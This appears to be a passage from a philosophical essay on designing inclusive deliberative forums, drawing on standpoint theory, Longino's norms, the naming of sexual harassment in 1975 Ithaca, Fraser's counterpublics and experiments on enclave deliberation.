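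While a care worker looks after her employer's children, someone else has to look after her own, or they go without care. Planners who count only the care that paying households receive will miss what her own household loses.

She also works where somebody else makes all the rules. If she complains, she may lose her job and, if she lives in, her place to live. A higher wage wouldn't change that, so valuing her work might have to include giving her some control over her hours and tasks. If the planners propose only that society honour care more, the praise could leave her worse off if she has no right to refuse extra work. An employer who tells her she is "one of the family" may be about to ask for an unpaid evening, and the image of the faithful servant that Collins criticized makes it harder to say no.

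The planners would ask whether a machine could care for a child or an old man well enough. The carer would also want to know what she would live on after a machine replaced her, and whether she would ever see the child again.

In the third step, critics might ask which planners employ domestic workers, since those planners would pay more under some possible answers. The fourth step matters if somebody proposes asking whether anyone should be allowed to hire a servant, and an organizer removes the question as unrealistic. Many domestic workers might agree with the organizer, because they need the job. With a public record, they could at least find out that the question was proposed and who removed it.

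A thoughtful planner could have come up with everything on this list without consulting domestic workers, so the example shows that a different starting point produces different considerations, but not that domestic workers have to take part. A forum could test whether they do by giving the same draft to planners who try to imagine the worker's position and to an organization of domestic workers, then asking judges who don't know which group wrote what to say which considerations matter. The worker's version also has gaps. It barely covers people who need care and can't get it, or relatives who provide it unpaid, which is a reason to keep the planners' question as well.

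### Longino's four norms

The philosopher Helen Longino argues that objectivity lies in how a community handles criticism. Rolin's *Philosophy of Science*, an overview of feminist work in the field, lists Longino's four norms. A community needs publicly recognized venues for criticism, such as journals and conferences. It needs uptake, meaning that members respond to criticism and sometimes change their minds. It needs shared standards, so that a critic can appeal to something the others already accept. It also needs tempered equality of intellectual authority, which allows for differences in expertise but rules out excluding people for their race or gender, or letting a view win because its supporters are powerful.

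The two designs would often lead to the same decision about care work. A community that met Longino's fourth norm would include domestic workers, and she values diverse perspectives partly because they produce new questions. Bueter (2024), in *Feminist Philosophy of Science*, cautions that diversity brings these benefits only if institutions also counter epistemic injustice.

Longino's and Harding's designs differ in what they require when everybody agrees. Longino holds that people's values may legitimately influence their background assumptions as long as nobody has challenged those assumptions. If everyone in the forum takes it for granted that somebody will be willing to do the cleaning, they can carry on. Harding would have them look for someone who doesn't take it for granted before they start.

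Longino's norms and Harding's approach would also treat a lost argument differently. Suppose a domestic worker asks the forum to discuss the right to refuse, and the majority explains, by standards everyone shares, why it thinks other questions matter more. The majority has then given her criticism uptake, and Longino's norms allow it to move on. Harding's approach still gives the forum a reason to keep the question, since the majority's sense of what matters may be what needs examining.

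A harder case is a member who wants the forum to ask whether women are naturally suited to care. According to Rolin, the philosopher Daniel Hicks worries that scientists with sexist views could use Longino's norms to demand a hearing wherever they are in the minority. Harding's method would give the organizers a reason to leave the question out, because the question doesn't start from the lives of the people it would harm. *Two Millian Arguments* discusses a more drastic proposal by the philosopher Philip Kitcher. He argues that political and epistemic bias in certain fields favours conclusions that threaten underprivileged people's freedom to live as they choose, and that this can justify limiting the inquiry. Longino expects free criticism to overcome such bias.

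Organizers who are allowed to remove offensive questions can also remove inconvenient ones, so it seems safer to answer this member once, in public, and record the answer. He would then be heard without controlling the agenda. Harding's method is more useful while people are drafting the questions, and Longino's norms are more useful once they are arguing about the answers.

### Why prefer one partial view to another?

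The bias paradox, which the philosopher Louise Antony named in 1993, also applies to the choice of questions. If nobody can judge neutrally between partial views, it isn't obvious why a forum should start with the domestic worker's view rather than the planner's. In one version that Engqvist sets out, standpoint theorists claim that some standpoints are less distorted than others, but by their own account nobody can know this.

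Heikes (2004) argues in *The bias paradox* that the paradox is a problem for every theory of knowledge that rejects absolute objectivity, not just for feminist ones. Planners who admit that they have a perspective also need to answer it.

Engqvist answers by distinguishing two kinds of justification. A belief is subjectively justified if it fits with the person's other beliefs, and objectively justified if that fit also tends to lead to the truth. He takes the claim that knowledge is situated to be about subjective justification and the claim of epistemic privilege to be about objective justification, so the two claims don't contradict each other. But the distinction doesn't help an organizer tell whose beliefs tend towards the truth. Rolin, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes her reply, instead denies that the judge has to be neutral. In any context people are entitled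 to take some claims for granted, and these can serve as the standard even though they are situated too.

Organizers could also compare what the different starting points produce. Rolin describes Elizabeth Anderson's criterion, by which one value judgment is more fruitful than another, for a given controversy, if it leads inquirers to a wider range of evidence that could support or undermine any side. In Engqvist's example, Josephine's starting point did better than Karl's. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that attention to gender in studies of netting, basketry and skeletal remains gave archaeologists more evidence and led them to re-examine established hypotheses. It also credits women's campaigns against family violence with helping to prompt research into violence against children, elders and male partners, so questions that began with one group's experience were extended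 to others. Because the evidence must be able to support or undermine any side, the domestic worker's questions meet the criterion only if they could also lead the forum to discover that many workers like the job and would keep it.

This reply is weaker in ethics. The philosopher Miriam Solomon objects, in Rolin's account, that such tests measure a value's usefulness for inquiry, not whether it is morally right. Bad values have sometimes led to good science, and good values to bad science. Harding (2015), in *Objectivity for Sciences from Below*, points out that military motives don't make weapons less reliable at killing. This fairly answers people who think political motives always spoil research. But everyone agrees about what a reliable weapon does, whereas people who disagree about ethics often can't agree on what a good result would be.

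The reply works in ethics up to a point, because people can agree that a question has turned up something relevant before they agree on the conclusion. A planner who already thinks exploitation is wrong will accept that it matters whether the worker can refuse, and can admit that she left this out of her draft. The reply stops working when the two sides disagree about what is relevant. Anderson allows emotional experiences to count as evidence for value judgments, but a planner who thinks that only total welfare matters will count a worker's resentment as a small loss of welfare and not as further evidence about right and wrong. He and the worker will each find their own questions more fruitful, so comparing results won't settle which of them is right.

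A forum could still start from marginalized lives for a more modest reason, which is that powerful people's questions usually reach the agenda without help. Adding the worker's questions takes some time, but leaving them out risks a mistake that nobody inside the forum will notice. This argument doesn't require her view to be more accurate than theirs.

### When marginalized lives conflict

Marginalized people also disagree with one another, and what helps one group can hurt another. Harding accepts this and says there is no typical woman's life to start from. Inquirers have to start from many lives, which conflict with each other and are often contradictory themselves. She thinks this is more feasible than it sounds, since anthropologists, conflict negotiators and domestic workers do it all the time.

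In the care example, the conflict might be between the domestic worker and a disabled man who has $600 a week of public money to pay for help at home. That pays for 40 hours at $15 an hour, but only 30 if her wage goes up to $20. Starting from her life, the forum would ask why she earns so little, and starting from his, why he can't get enough help to leave the house. It can't give both of them what they want on this budget, but it can ask both questions, and asking them together leads it to ask who set the budget at $600 and what they spent the rest on. This is an advantage of Harding's view that marginalized lives supply questions and not answers, because the forum can pursue questions from conflicting lives together, while conflicting answers can't both be right.

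Harding offers no rule, though, for choosing among questions when there are too many to consider, for example when sixty come in and there is time for ten. Ranking them by how oppressed their proposers are would require a scale that nobody has, and would encourage groups to compete over who is worse off. It might be better to fill some of the places by lottery and let questions that aren't drawn return in a later round. The long reflection has an advantage over an assembly that meets for a few weekends. If it lasts for centuries, a question that misses one round can wait for another, provided that nobody makes the irreversible choice in the meantime.

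## Finding moral concepts that official forums lack

A lottery for places on the agenda helps only people who can already put their question into words. The domestic worker could ask whether she would be able to refuse, since everyone knows what refusing is. Some wrongs have had no name, so the people who suffered them struggled to raise them with anyone, let alone an official.

### How a concept goes missing

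People revise their concepts when those concepts don't fit their experience. But a concept that fits one person's life badly may fit another's well, and the second person will see nothing wrong with it unless somebody tells her. If some groups have little say in professions such as law and journalism, where people develop and spread new concepts, the shared vocabulary will serve those groups less well than it serves everyone else. Toole gives the example of legal scholarship, which shapes what people think of as unlawful. It neglected sexual harassment, date rape and marital rape while women had no part in it.

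Fricker also uses sexual harassment as an example of hermeneutical injustice. The case is unusually well documented, partly because the women involved recorded one of their meetings.

### Carmita Wood and the women of Ithaca

Carmita Wood, a mother of four, worked as an administrative assistant to a professor at Cornell University. She resigned because the stress of fending off his sexual advances had made her physically ill. New York State refused her unemployment benefits, and she appealed. *Working Women Join to Fight Sexual Exploitation*, a press release by her supporters (Farley, Meyer and Sauvigné, 1975), reports that officials had called her reasons "personal" and "non-compelling".

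Wood had asked for help from Lin Farley, a former reporter who was teaching a course on women and work at Cornell. Baker (2005) explains in *How Did Diverse Activists in the Second Wave of the Women's Movement* that Farley had found little written on the subject, so she had asked her students to talk about their own jobs. Every woman there had quit or lost a job at least once because of men's behavior. Farley's colleague Karen Sauvigné recalled that none of them had ever told anyone.

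Farley, Sauvigné and their colleague Susan Meyer needed a name for the subject of a public meeting they had decided to hold. According to the journalist Erin Blakemore, the group considered "coercion" and "intimidation" before choosing "sexual harassment", because Farley wanted everyone to talk about the same thing. The press release of 3 April 1975, one of the first places "sexual harassment" appeared in print, still uses "sexual exploitation" in its title and "sexual intimidation" further down.

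In the same release, Wood compares pinching, leering and propositions to poor lighting and bad ventilation. The comparison probably mattered as much as the name. The state had treated what happened to her as part of her private life, but she described it as a working condition, which is an employer's responsibility.

On 4 May, 275 women came to the meeting, and about twenty testified. In August the *New York Times* ran a story that more than a dozen other newspapers picked up.

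Wood's claim was about unemployment benefits, but the idea entered federal law through Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bans race and sex discrimination in employment. Several women who had lost their jobs after refusing their bosses' sexual advances had already sued under it. Between 1974 and 1976, six federal district courts issued opinions in such cases, and five ruled against the women, reasoning that the harassment was a personal matter. The first victory came in April 1976, and in July 1977 a federal appeals court held in *Barnes v. Costle* that sexual harassment violated Title VII.

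The early activism focused on bosses who demanded sex in return for a job or a promotion. Women in construction and coal mining, whose male co-workers were trying to drive them out, pressed officials to count a hostile working environment as harassment too. The Supreme Court recognized both kinds of harassment in 1986, in *Meritor Savings Bank v. Vinson*.

### The steps of consciousness-raising

The women's actions in Ithaca can be divided into five steps. Working Women United's *Speak-Out on Sexual Harassment of Women at Work* (1975), the transcript of the May meeting, shows most of these steps. Several speakers also described what happened when they took the same complaints to officials.

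1. **Private report.** A woman tells others what happened to her without having to prove it. The meeting allowed no debate and no press, and the organizers offered to switch off the tape recorder for anyone who came up from the audience. Official bodies take reports too, but making one can be risky. A mailroom worker said that a personnel officer promised her confidentiality, then warned her that she would be sued if she told anyone else.
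2. **Recognition of a pattern.** The women hear one another's reports. Wood told the meeting that she had thought she was alone. People who file claims at an unemployment office rarely compare them, so only the officials are in a position to see a pattern.
3. **Naming.** The group agrees on a word. An official body usually has its headings before the complaint arrives. A secretary described how her boss persecuted her after she stopped dating him. The personnel director, she said, cared only about whether he was touching her.
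4. **Testing against further cases.** People try the word on situations its inventors may not have had in mind. One waitress applied it to customers. Another woman applied it to employers who had passed her over because they didn't find her attractive enough.
5. **Public use.** Journalists, unions and courts take up the word, and people who weren't at the meeting can use it to make a claim.

Official forums are usually well equipped for public use but lack any way for complainants to meet one another or to rename what they are complaining about.

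But a central forum could be better at recognizing patterns. Suppose each of 60 local offices gets two claims like Wood's a year, among 200 resignations that it records as personal. Each office has little reason to notice them. A central office would have 120 such claims, enough to make someone curious, but only if it keeps the claimants' own words. If it receives just the headings, it can't distinguish those 120 claims from the rest of the 12,000 "personal" resignations.

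The Alliance Against Sexual Coercion, a group in Cambridge, Massachusetts, did this kind of pooling in August 1976. It asked more than 200 rape crisis centres and working women's groups whether they heard from women with this problem. Baker reports that every group that answered had received such calls, and none had a programme to help.

### Who lacked the concept?

Fricker argues that a gap in the shared concepts kept women like Wood from fully understanding their own experience. In *Two Kinds of Unknowing* (2011), Rebecca Mason objects that Fricker treats the dominant group's concepts as if they belonged to everyone. A marginalized group may understand its experience well and talk about it in its own terms while the dominant group remains ignorant of it. Mason thinks the dominant group can be blamed for this ignorance, and that Fricker's account misses the bad habits that sustain it.

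The transcript gives both of them some support. Wood knew why she had left her job, and she objected when the state called her reasons personal. She hadn't known how many other women had left for the same reason. But the secretary said she had believed that the problem was her own inability to cope. Another woman, whose employer had attacked her when she was about sixteen, spent years thinking she must have brought it on herself. These two women knew what had been done to them but were confused about who was to blame. Their accounts of that confusion are recollections, though, and the organizers' opening speech or weeks of preparation may have influenced them.

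Gaile Pohlhaus's *Relational Knowing and Epistemic Injustice* (2012) describes "willful hermeneutical ignorance", in which people in dominant positions refuse to acknowledge concepts that marginalized people have developed from their own experience. A factory worker at the meeting described something similar. On the day activists handed out leaflets at her plant, the men began laughing and yelling "That's sexual harassment!" whenever anybody did anything. They had learned the phrase within hours, and they were making it very hard for anyone there to use it seriously.

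The philosopher Kristie Dotson calls the resulting harm "contributory injustice". A listener who keeps using prejudiced concepts when better ones are available prevents the speaker from contributing what she knows. In the master's thesis *Epistemic Injustice in White Academic Feminism*, Donnelly argues that white feminist academics treat the work of women of colour with willful ignorance, and that this leads to contributory injustice.

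In *White Feminist Gaslighting*, Berenstain brings a similar charge against Fricker herself. Fricker's account makes it look as though nobody understood workplace harassment until the Cornell group named it. Berenstain replies that women of colour have theorized harassment for as long as they have experienced it, and that Black women's particular vulnerability to it goes back to slavery.

The lawsuits support her account of the order of events. Three of the six women behind the early federal cases, Paulette Barnes, Diane Williams and Margaret Miller, were Black, and the court had ruled on Barnes's case by August 1974, eight months before the Ithaca press release. Barnes and Williams worked at federal agencies that dealt with race discrimination. Baker argues that the three women's familiarity with such discrimination helped them see sexual demands at work as discrimination too, and that they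 thought of using the precedents on racial harassment. They had most of the concept before the phrase "sexual harassment" came into use.

Berenstain goes further, arguing that women of colour are primarily responsible for public knowledge of sexual harassment. Baker's history spreads the credit more widely. In her account, Black women won many of the decisive cases, mostly white and middle-class activists organized much of the early consciousness-raising, and women in blue-collar jobs broadened the definition. Someone who looked for new concepts only in discussion groups would have found the Ithaca women but missed Barnes.

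### Missing concepts and refused ones

A forum therefore has to work out whether a concept doesn't exist yet or whether it exists and the forum won't use it. If nobody has the concept, people need time, privacy and the company of others with similar experiences to develop it. The forum could pay for them to meet on their own before asking them anything. Writers on democracy call such groups counterpublics. If the forum is refusing to use a concept, more meetings will do little good, because people have already developed it.

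Refusing a concept isn't always unjust. A judge could understand exactly what Barnes meant and honestly think that Title VII didn't cover it. A forum could distinguish this from refusal without understanding by requiring anyone who rejects a concept to first explain it in terms its users accept as accurate, which the men in the factory probably couldn't have done. The forum could also apply both the group's concept and its own headings to a batch of old cases, publish every case where the results differ, and let another panel hear appeals.

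Appeals mattered in the American cases, where higher courts reversed several of the early defeats. Judge Spottswood Robinson, who wrote the *Barnes* opinion, had been a civil rights leader before he became a judge. In another appeal, outside organizations filed a brief supporting the woman who had sued, and her lawyer packed the courtroom with students. Baker thinks publicity also helped, so it is hard to say how much appeals would achieve in a forum that no outsiders were watching.

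Organizers who mistake the refusal of a concept for its absence will run workshops to help people find words they have had for years. If they instead assume that a missing concept already exists, they will ask for a definition people can't give yet, and may conclude from the silence that nothing is wrong.

### What people bring into the room

Even a forum that excludes no contributions starts with the concepts its members bring. Pottle (2024), in *Democratic Equality Beyond Deliberation*, argues that if the ideas in general circulation mostly reflect the outlook of advantaged groups, marginalized speakers will be at a disadvantage even when everybody follows the rules and listens politely. Pottle therefore rejects the view, held by many theorists of democracy, that people deliberate as equals when each speaker's influence depends on how good her reasons are.

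Criminal justice is one of his examples. Support for the death penalty in the United States has fallen, and researchers attribute this to the argument that courts sometimes condemn innocent people. That argument is compatible with the assumption that guilty people deserve to suffer. A former prisoner who wants to challenge that assumption has to do so in a debate that people like him did not help shape, before an audience that sees punishment as natural.

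Pottle thinks Fricker puts too much weight on exchanges between individuals. In a country of hundreds of millions, strangers share concepts largely because the same institutions broadcast them. He describes three ways the market skews American news. Advertisers and subscription managers want readers with money, so editors choose subjects and angles that appeal to those readers. Publishers also cater to the largest and most uniform group in their market. Journalism pays so badly and offers so little security that people from disadvantaged groups have trouble staying in it. One result is that television news overrepresents African Americans in its crime coverage, and people who often watch local news are more likely to hold false beliefs about how much crime there is and who commits it.

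The harassment case fits his view of how concepts spread. It took an institution to spread the phrase beyond Ithaca, and Sauvigné credited the *New York Times* story with bringing sexual harassment to public attention. But the editors still treated the subject as a private matter, running the story in the family and style section.

Pottle's argument works better for the crime example than for retribution. A forum can correct a false belief about crime rates by handing out statistics. It is less clear that the news made retribution seem natural, since people believed that wrongdoers deserve to suffer long before newspapers existed. But prisoners can hardly take part in the debate about prisons, which is unfair wherever the belief in retribution came from.

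He proposes making news organizations not-for-profit. This would weaken their incentive to please rich readers, though rich donors might take those readers' place. Either way, a forum that meets next year can't change what its members grew up watching, or the text that language models learned from, which may have left similar gaps in the models. But the forum could ask members what they think the problem is before the first briefing, and then commission one of the briefings from people who would describe the problem differently.

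### Signs that something is missing

Probably the easiest sign of a missing concept to spot is that people keep bringing a complaint to the wrong place. Women were calling rape crisis centres about their bosses because they had nowhere better to call. The Cambridge group first hoped that the centres would take on the problem, but later decided that rape and sexual harassment were very different issues. A forum can look for such complaints by checking how much it files under "personal" or "other" and reading a sample of the original submissions.

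Distress that people can't explain is harder to record. An eighteen-year-old who had served beer to jeering students told the Ithaca meeting that at the time she hadn't thought the situation was crazy, only that the job made her "uptight", and she quit. A forum that weighs only stated arguments would have learned nothing from her. It would have to look at what people do as well as what they say, for instance whether they keep leaving the same kind of job or getting ill in it.

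Agreement can also come too easily. When the secretary took her complaint to the university's ombudsman and later to a dean, both said that everyone should behave professionally. Nobody could object to that principle, but she was still the one who had to change jobs. If a forum settles on a principle within minutes, its organizers can give members several specific cases and see whether they apply the principle the same way.

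All of these signs can have innocent explanations. The form may be badly designed, the illness may have another cause, and people may agree quickly because the answer is obvious. The signs are still useful for deciding where to look.

### Telling a discovery from a coinage

Many new moral concepts don't reflect any knowledge. In 1851 the American physician Samuel Cartwright coined "drapetomania" for a supposed disease that made enslaved people run away. Cartwright's word came from the powerful, but people who feel powerless can make the same mistake. On "incel" forums, men who describe themselves as involuntarily celibate have compared private grievances, found what they take to be a pattern, invented a vocabulary for it, applied it to new cases and publicized it. Going through all five steps doesn't show that women have wronged them.

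People at the Ithaca meeting couldn't have told the difference, because the organizers asked the audience not to challenge or comment on anything a speaker said. This made it safe to talk, but it also prevented anyone from objecting that a case didn't belong. Nemy's *New York Times* story, *Women Begin to Speak Out Against Sexual Harassment at Work*, reports that more than 70% of the 185 women who answered the organizers' questionnaire had experienced harassment. Some of them had come to a meeting about harassment, so the figure is weak evidence of how common harassment was among women in general. The organizers also sent the questionnaire to members of a civil service employees' association who were unfamiliar with the issue, but the story doesn't give their answers separately.

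An official forum is better placed to test the concept, because it can hear both sides and pay for a proper survey. It could begin by asking whether the concept leads to facts that people who dislike it can check. In Nemy's story, about a third of the women said they had ignored the behaviour, and in 75% of those cases it continued or got worse. If a better sample shows the same pattern, that counts against the view that harassment is a joke which stops when nobody reacts. The US government later surveyed the federal workplace, in what Baker calls the first comprehensive scientific survey of the problem, and also found extensive harassment of women.

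The forum could also ask what the concept rules out. For example, "colorism", which helped Toole make sense of her meeting with the recruiter, applies only if skin colour was the reason for the treatment. Researchers can look for a pattern in film casting by counting roles, but nobody can now check why one recruiter left in a hurry, and he may have been late. Even a false explanation can make a puzzling memory suddenly seem clear.

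A concept has more independent support when people who disagree about the causes of a wrong still recognize the same cases than when it makes sense only to people who accept one theory. Farley blamed harassment on men's need to control women's labour, while Freada Klein of the Cambridge group criticized her for leaving out class and race. They argued about this in print, but neither doubted that harassment was happening.

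Usefulness is a poorer test of a concept. Pottle notes that classical pragmatists such as John Dewey judged a revised concept by how well it guided action. But slaveholders could have found it useful to have the concept of "drapetomania", a supposed mental illness that made enslaved people run away, so a forum would have to ask whom a concept helps and what it helps them do.

A forum could also test a new concept by describing the cases in plain words, without the new term, to people who have no stake in them. Most people in 1975 would probably have agreed that a typist shouldn't have to sleep with her boss to keep her job. Once they knew how often this happened, they needed no new principle to see that it was wrong. The plaintiffs who borrowed from the law on race were also extending a principle that the courts already accepted. This test helps much less with a concept that depends on a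 new principle, such as one that gives moral weight to something most people think has none. People who reject the principle will see nothing wrong in the cases described, whether or not something is wrong.

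## Giving groups forums of their own

The women in Ithaca called their own meeting, with no officials in charge, and there they worked out what had happened to them. The political philosopher Nancy Fraser thinks subordinated groups always need forums of their own, because a single shared forum puts them at a disadvantage even if it excludes nobody.

### Fraser's case against a single public

In *Rethinking the Public Sphere* (1990), Fraser critiques the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who in 1962 described the rise of the "public sphere", the arena in which citizens discuss their common affairs. In early modern Europe, private people began meeting to debate public matters and hold the state to account. They were supposed to set aside birth and fortune and argue as if they were equals. Habermas knew that these gatherings shut most people out, but he thought the ideal was sound.

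Fraser objects that people don't remove a difference in status by agreeing to ignore it. Historians have found that the debates followed rules of style and decorum that marked rank and made it hard for women and poorer men to take part as equals. Pretending the difference isn't there usually helps people with higher status, since anyone who brings it up is breaking the rules. Fraser wants participants to discuss their inequalities openly. She also thinks they can't fully deliberate as equals until society eliminates those inequalities.

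Fraser argues that peasants, workers and women had rival publics from the start, in reply to Habermas, who saw the spread of additional publics as a sign of decline. American women who couldn't vote, for instance, ran their own charitable and moral reform societies. Fraser calls such arenas "subaltern counterpublics". Members of a subordinated group use them to work out their own account of who they are and what they need. Without these arenas, they could only talk under the supervision of more powerful people.

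The political scientist Jane Mansbridge, whom Fraser quotes, adds that barring appeals to self-interest from a forum makes it harder for weaker members to discover that its "we" leaves them out. The long reflection seems especially prone to this problem. If the question is what would be best for humanity, a member who says a plan would be bad for her own people may seem to have missed the point.

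Counterpublics let people withdraw and regroup, but Fraser thinks they should also prepare people to address everyone else. Most people used to think of domestic violence as a private matter between a few couples. Feminists developed the view among themselves that it was widespread and systemic, then argued publicly until others accepted it as a common concern. Mansbridge similarly recommends that people "oscillate between protected enclaves", where they can explore ideas with encouragement, and a broader, more hostile setting where they have to test them.

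Fraser admits that some counterpublics are anti-democratic and that even egalitarian ones can exclude people. She defends counterpublics because they force others to argue for assumptions that nobody had questioned. According to *Feminism, Capitalism, and Critique* (2017), the idea of several contending publics is now well established among theorists of deliberative democracy.

Fraser argues that even an equal society would need several publics if it contained several cultures. No forum is culturally neutral, so if there were only one, some people would have to adopt another group's way of speaking to take part. If she is right, ending inequality before a long reflection would not make counterpublics unnecessary as long as several cultures took part.

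### Do separate groups become more extreme?

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein warned in 2002 that people who deliberate with like-minded others tend to end up with more extreme versions of their original views. They hear mostly arguments for their own side, and those with doubts keep quiet to avoid losing standing in the group. Factual mistakes can also spread, because nobody corrects them. But Sunstein accepted that some isolation is useful, since low-status people often say little in mixed groups and some ideas would never emerge there.

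In *Deliberative democracy and inequality*, Karpowitz, Raphael and Hammond (2009) studied a separate forum for disadvantaged people. In October 2006, organizers at Santa Clara University in California recruited twelve people from groups least likely to have broadband at home, including low-income, Black, Hispanic, elderly, disabled and rural residents. Over three weekends, the panel questioned eleven experts about a planned public wireless network in Silicon Valley and agreed on recommendations.

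The share of panelists who could explain how broadband differs from dial-up rose from two-thirds to over 90%. After the first weekend, many couldn't name anything the group disagreed about, but by the end all twelve could. The longest arguments ended in compromises. Some members insisted on free service for poor households, while others feared people wouldn't value what they hadn't paid for, so the panel asked for a "free or discounted" service with the same speed and privacy as the full-price one. The panel also raised users' privacy and the public's role in overseeing the network, neither of which was in the organizers' briefing.

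The group doesn't seem to have suppressed its doubts, but the study had no mixed panel for comparison, only 15 controls who didn't deliberate. Seven of the twelve panelists had college degrees and seven already had broadband at home, partly because the organizers wanted enough people who could say whether it was worth having. More disadvantaged people might have found the process harder.

A larger experiment in Finland tested Sunstein's warning more directly. Grönlund, Herne and Setälä (2013), in *Deliberation within and across Enclaves*, surveyed people in the Turku region about immigration, left out those with moderate views, and brought 207 of the rest together in groups of about eight. Some groups contained only critics of immigration, some contained only supporters, and others had four of each. Everyone received the same factual briefing, and moderators enforced rules about being respectful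 and giving reasons. A control group only filled in surveys. This table gives average opinions on a scale from 0 (against immigration) to 14 (in favour).

| Group | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critics among critics | 5.05 | 5.73 | +0.67 |
| Critics in mixed groups | 4.33 | 6.12 | +1.80 |
| Critics who only answered surveys | 4.21 | 4.70 | +0.50 |
| Supporters among supporters | 10.44 | 10.73 | +0.29 |
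| Supporters in mixed groups | 9.95 | 9.90 | −0.06 |
| Supporters who only answered surveys | 10.06 | 9.55 | −0.51 |

Sunstein's theory predicts that critics of immigration who talk only to other critics will become more hostile to it. The main finding of Grönlund and colleagues' *Does enclave deliberation polarize opinions?* (2015) is that they became less hostile. But deliberation may not explain most of the change, because critics who stayed at home moved nearly as far. Grönlund and colleagues suggest that the surveys made people think. Another possible reason is that people chosen for their extreme answers tend to give milder ones when asked again.

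Supporters in the control group, who stayed at home, drifted half a point towards the middle, while those who met other supporters moved 0.3 points away from it. That difference of about 0.8 points is some polarization, but not much on a 14-point scale. The comparison is rough because the groups started from different averages.

Across all participants, the share of correct answers to questions about immigration rose from 43% to 63%, and the like-minded groups gained about as much as the others.

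*Deliberation and Polarization*, a preprint about a laboratory experiment with 216 people, also reports that like-minded groups became more moderate. Participants divided real money between themselves and a local refugee organization, and discussion moved them towards a fairer split. The effect disappeared when they went back to deciding alone. By contrast, the Finnish critics' change had grown slightly three weeks later.

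Both experiments grouped people by their opinions or behaviour, whereas members of a counterpublic have a similar position in society and may disagree about almost everything else. Karpowitz and colleagues distinguish between shared views, shared position and shared identity. A counterpublic may also meet for years without a neutral moderator or a briefing from the other side, and Sunstein's warning still seems reasonable for such a group.

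Moving towards an extreme isn't necessarily a mistake, either. Karpowitz and colleagues point out that abolishing slavery was an extreme position in the United States in the early 1800s. In *What drives the polarisation and moderation of opinions?* (2017), Lindell, Bächtiger and colleagues also reject the usual assumption that polarization is suspect and moderation desirable. A common forum could assess whether a group knows the facts and can state the best argument against its own view, rather than how far its opinion has moved.

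### Two assemblies of women in Budapest

In autumn 2025, Districts II and VI of Budapest each ran an all-women citizens' assembly with DemNet, a Hungarian foundation. At a Council of Europe roundtable, District II's mayor, Gergely Őrsi, called his district's assembly the first of its kind in the world.

*Buda's Game-Changing Women's Assembly* (2026), on the city blog Budappest, reports that 46 randomly selected women met over five weekends in District II, and that the district council approved their 16 recommendations on 19 February 2026. An earlier post on the blog, *Making Budapest More Inclusive*, puts the number at 51 women per district, so perhaps a few dropped out. *Budapest's Women-Only Citizens' Assemblies*, from Innovation in Politics, describes the recommendations as binding and says the project also produced a permanent Women's Council. But if the district council had to approve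 the recommendations, the women's own decision can't have made them binding.

That approval rate is unusual for advice, though a council can approve a proposal without ever funding it. It is also hard to tell what difference the absence of men made, because neither district ran a mixed assembly on the same questions. In *Legitimacy, Voice, and Gender in the Context of Women-Only Citizens' Assemblies*, Bordos and Perpek (2026) use the texts of the recommendations, interviews with facilitators and a focus group of participants to ask whether the recommendations challenged gender roles. They also ask whether such assemblies are legitimate or risk reinforcing separation. The results affect men in District II too, which is a good reason for an elected council to make the final decision.

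### Who convenes the forum, when, and with what power

Someone first has to decide which groups get a forum. Workshop notes from the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, list three kinds of disadvantaged people: those who have long had little political influence, those in a weak position on a particular topic, and those unlikely to speak up in a meeting. Only the first two seem to call for a separate forum, because someone who is merely shy, such as a quiet landlord at a hearing on rents, may just need a good chairperson.

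Fraser's worry about supervision is a reason not to let the common forum run the separate one. In California and Budapest, outsiders chose the members and arranged the briefings. Random selection prevents a group's leaders from picking their friends, but it brings together strangers, who have only a few days to do what consciousness-raising groups did over months. The common forum could instead pay for the meetings and let the group choose its facilitator and topics, though the group's better-placed members might then take over.

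It also matters whether the separate forum meets only beforehand or continues alongside the common one. Suppose domestic workers agree in their own forum to ask for a right to refuse extra work, and the common forum later redrafts this as a right to *request* different duties. The workers' few delegates can take the draft back to their forum if it is still meeting, but otherwise they must judge on the spot whether they have lost anything. Going back and forth is slow, and delegates who must always check with their group find it hard to compromise, but an inquiry that lasts for centuries could accept the delay.

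*Affinity Groups, Enclave Deliberation, and Equity* (Abdullah, Karpowitz and Raphael, 2016) describes several ways of building such meetings into larger processes that also include representative samples of the public. One example is a series of dialogues on racism run by the American organization Everyday Democracy.

The forum's conclusions could serve as advice, as a compulsory item on the common agenda, or as a veto. Fraser similarly distinguishes "weak publics", which only form opinions, from "strong publics", such as parliaments, which also make decisions. Karpowitz and colleagues think one-off advice may produce the best discussion. They argue that people won't work hard if nothing depends on the result, that interest groups will try to pack the panel if a lot depends on it, and that a permanent advisory body may grow too close to the government. But this argument is about the quality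 of the discussion, and a group can discuss a problem very well without anyone acting on its conclusions.

Norway is an example of this. The Sámi, an Indigenous people, have their own elected parliament there, so they already had what Fraser recommends. *Epistemic Justice and Decolonial Intersectional Futures in Deliberative Democracy* (Slaviero, 2025) examines how the government consulted the Sámi Parliament on the Education Act of 2023. The government had not consulted Sámi representatives about the drafting committee's members or task. The Sámi Parliament submitted concrete proposals on how schools should teach Sámi children their languages and cultures, but the education ministry included none of them in the public hearings. Norway's national parliament did not consult Sámi representatives in the final stages. The Act passed even though the Sámi Parliament withheld its consent.

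Slaviero relies on documents and interviews with the Sámi Parliament's employees, and she doesn't give the ministry's reasons. Some proposals may have been impractical or too expensive. But because the ministry left all of them out of the hearings, nobody else could judge whether it was right to reject them. The Sámi Parliament had the words for what it wanted and could address the wider public, but it had no way to make the government answer.

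A compulsory agenda item would have helped with this by requiring the ministry to publish the proposals as the Sámi Parliament wrote them and reply to each one before anybody voted. The Sámi Parliament had also asked to draw up the consultation guidelines jointly, and according to Slaviero the authorities ignored that request too.

A real veto would have been stronger, but the more groups hold one, the fewer proposals get through. If ten groups each have a veto, and each independently blocks one proposal in ten, only about 35% of proposals pass. With twenty groups, about 12% do. Vetoes also protect existing arrangements, which is bad for the people those arrangements harm. They make more sense for irreversible choices, since a blocked proposal can come back later. Even then, a group could use its veto to extract unrelated favours. A right to delay a decision for a fixed time and demand published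 reasons would be less open to abuse.

### One forum or many

Fraser's argument rules out a single forum with nothing beneath it, but it allows a common forum that groups enter from forums of their own. Her ideal society has many publics, "including at least one" where people deliberate as equals across their differences about policy that concerns them all. An inquiry can be centralized through a single venue, control of the agenda, or a common verdict. Counterpublics replace the single venue with several, and they weaken control of the agenda if they can add items to it, but they don't rule out a common verdict. Fraser asks whether a central parliament should have authority over society's basic rules, but says that she doesn't know the answer to most such questions.

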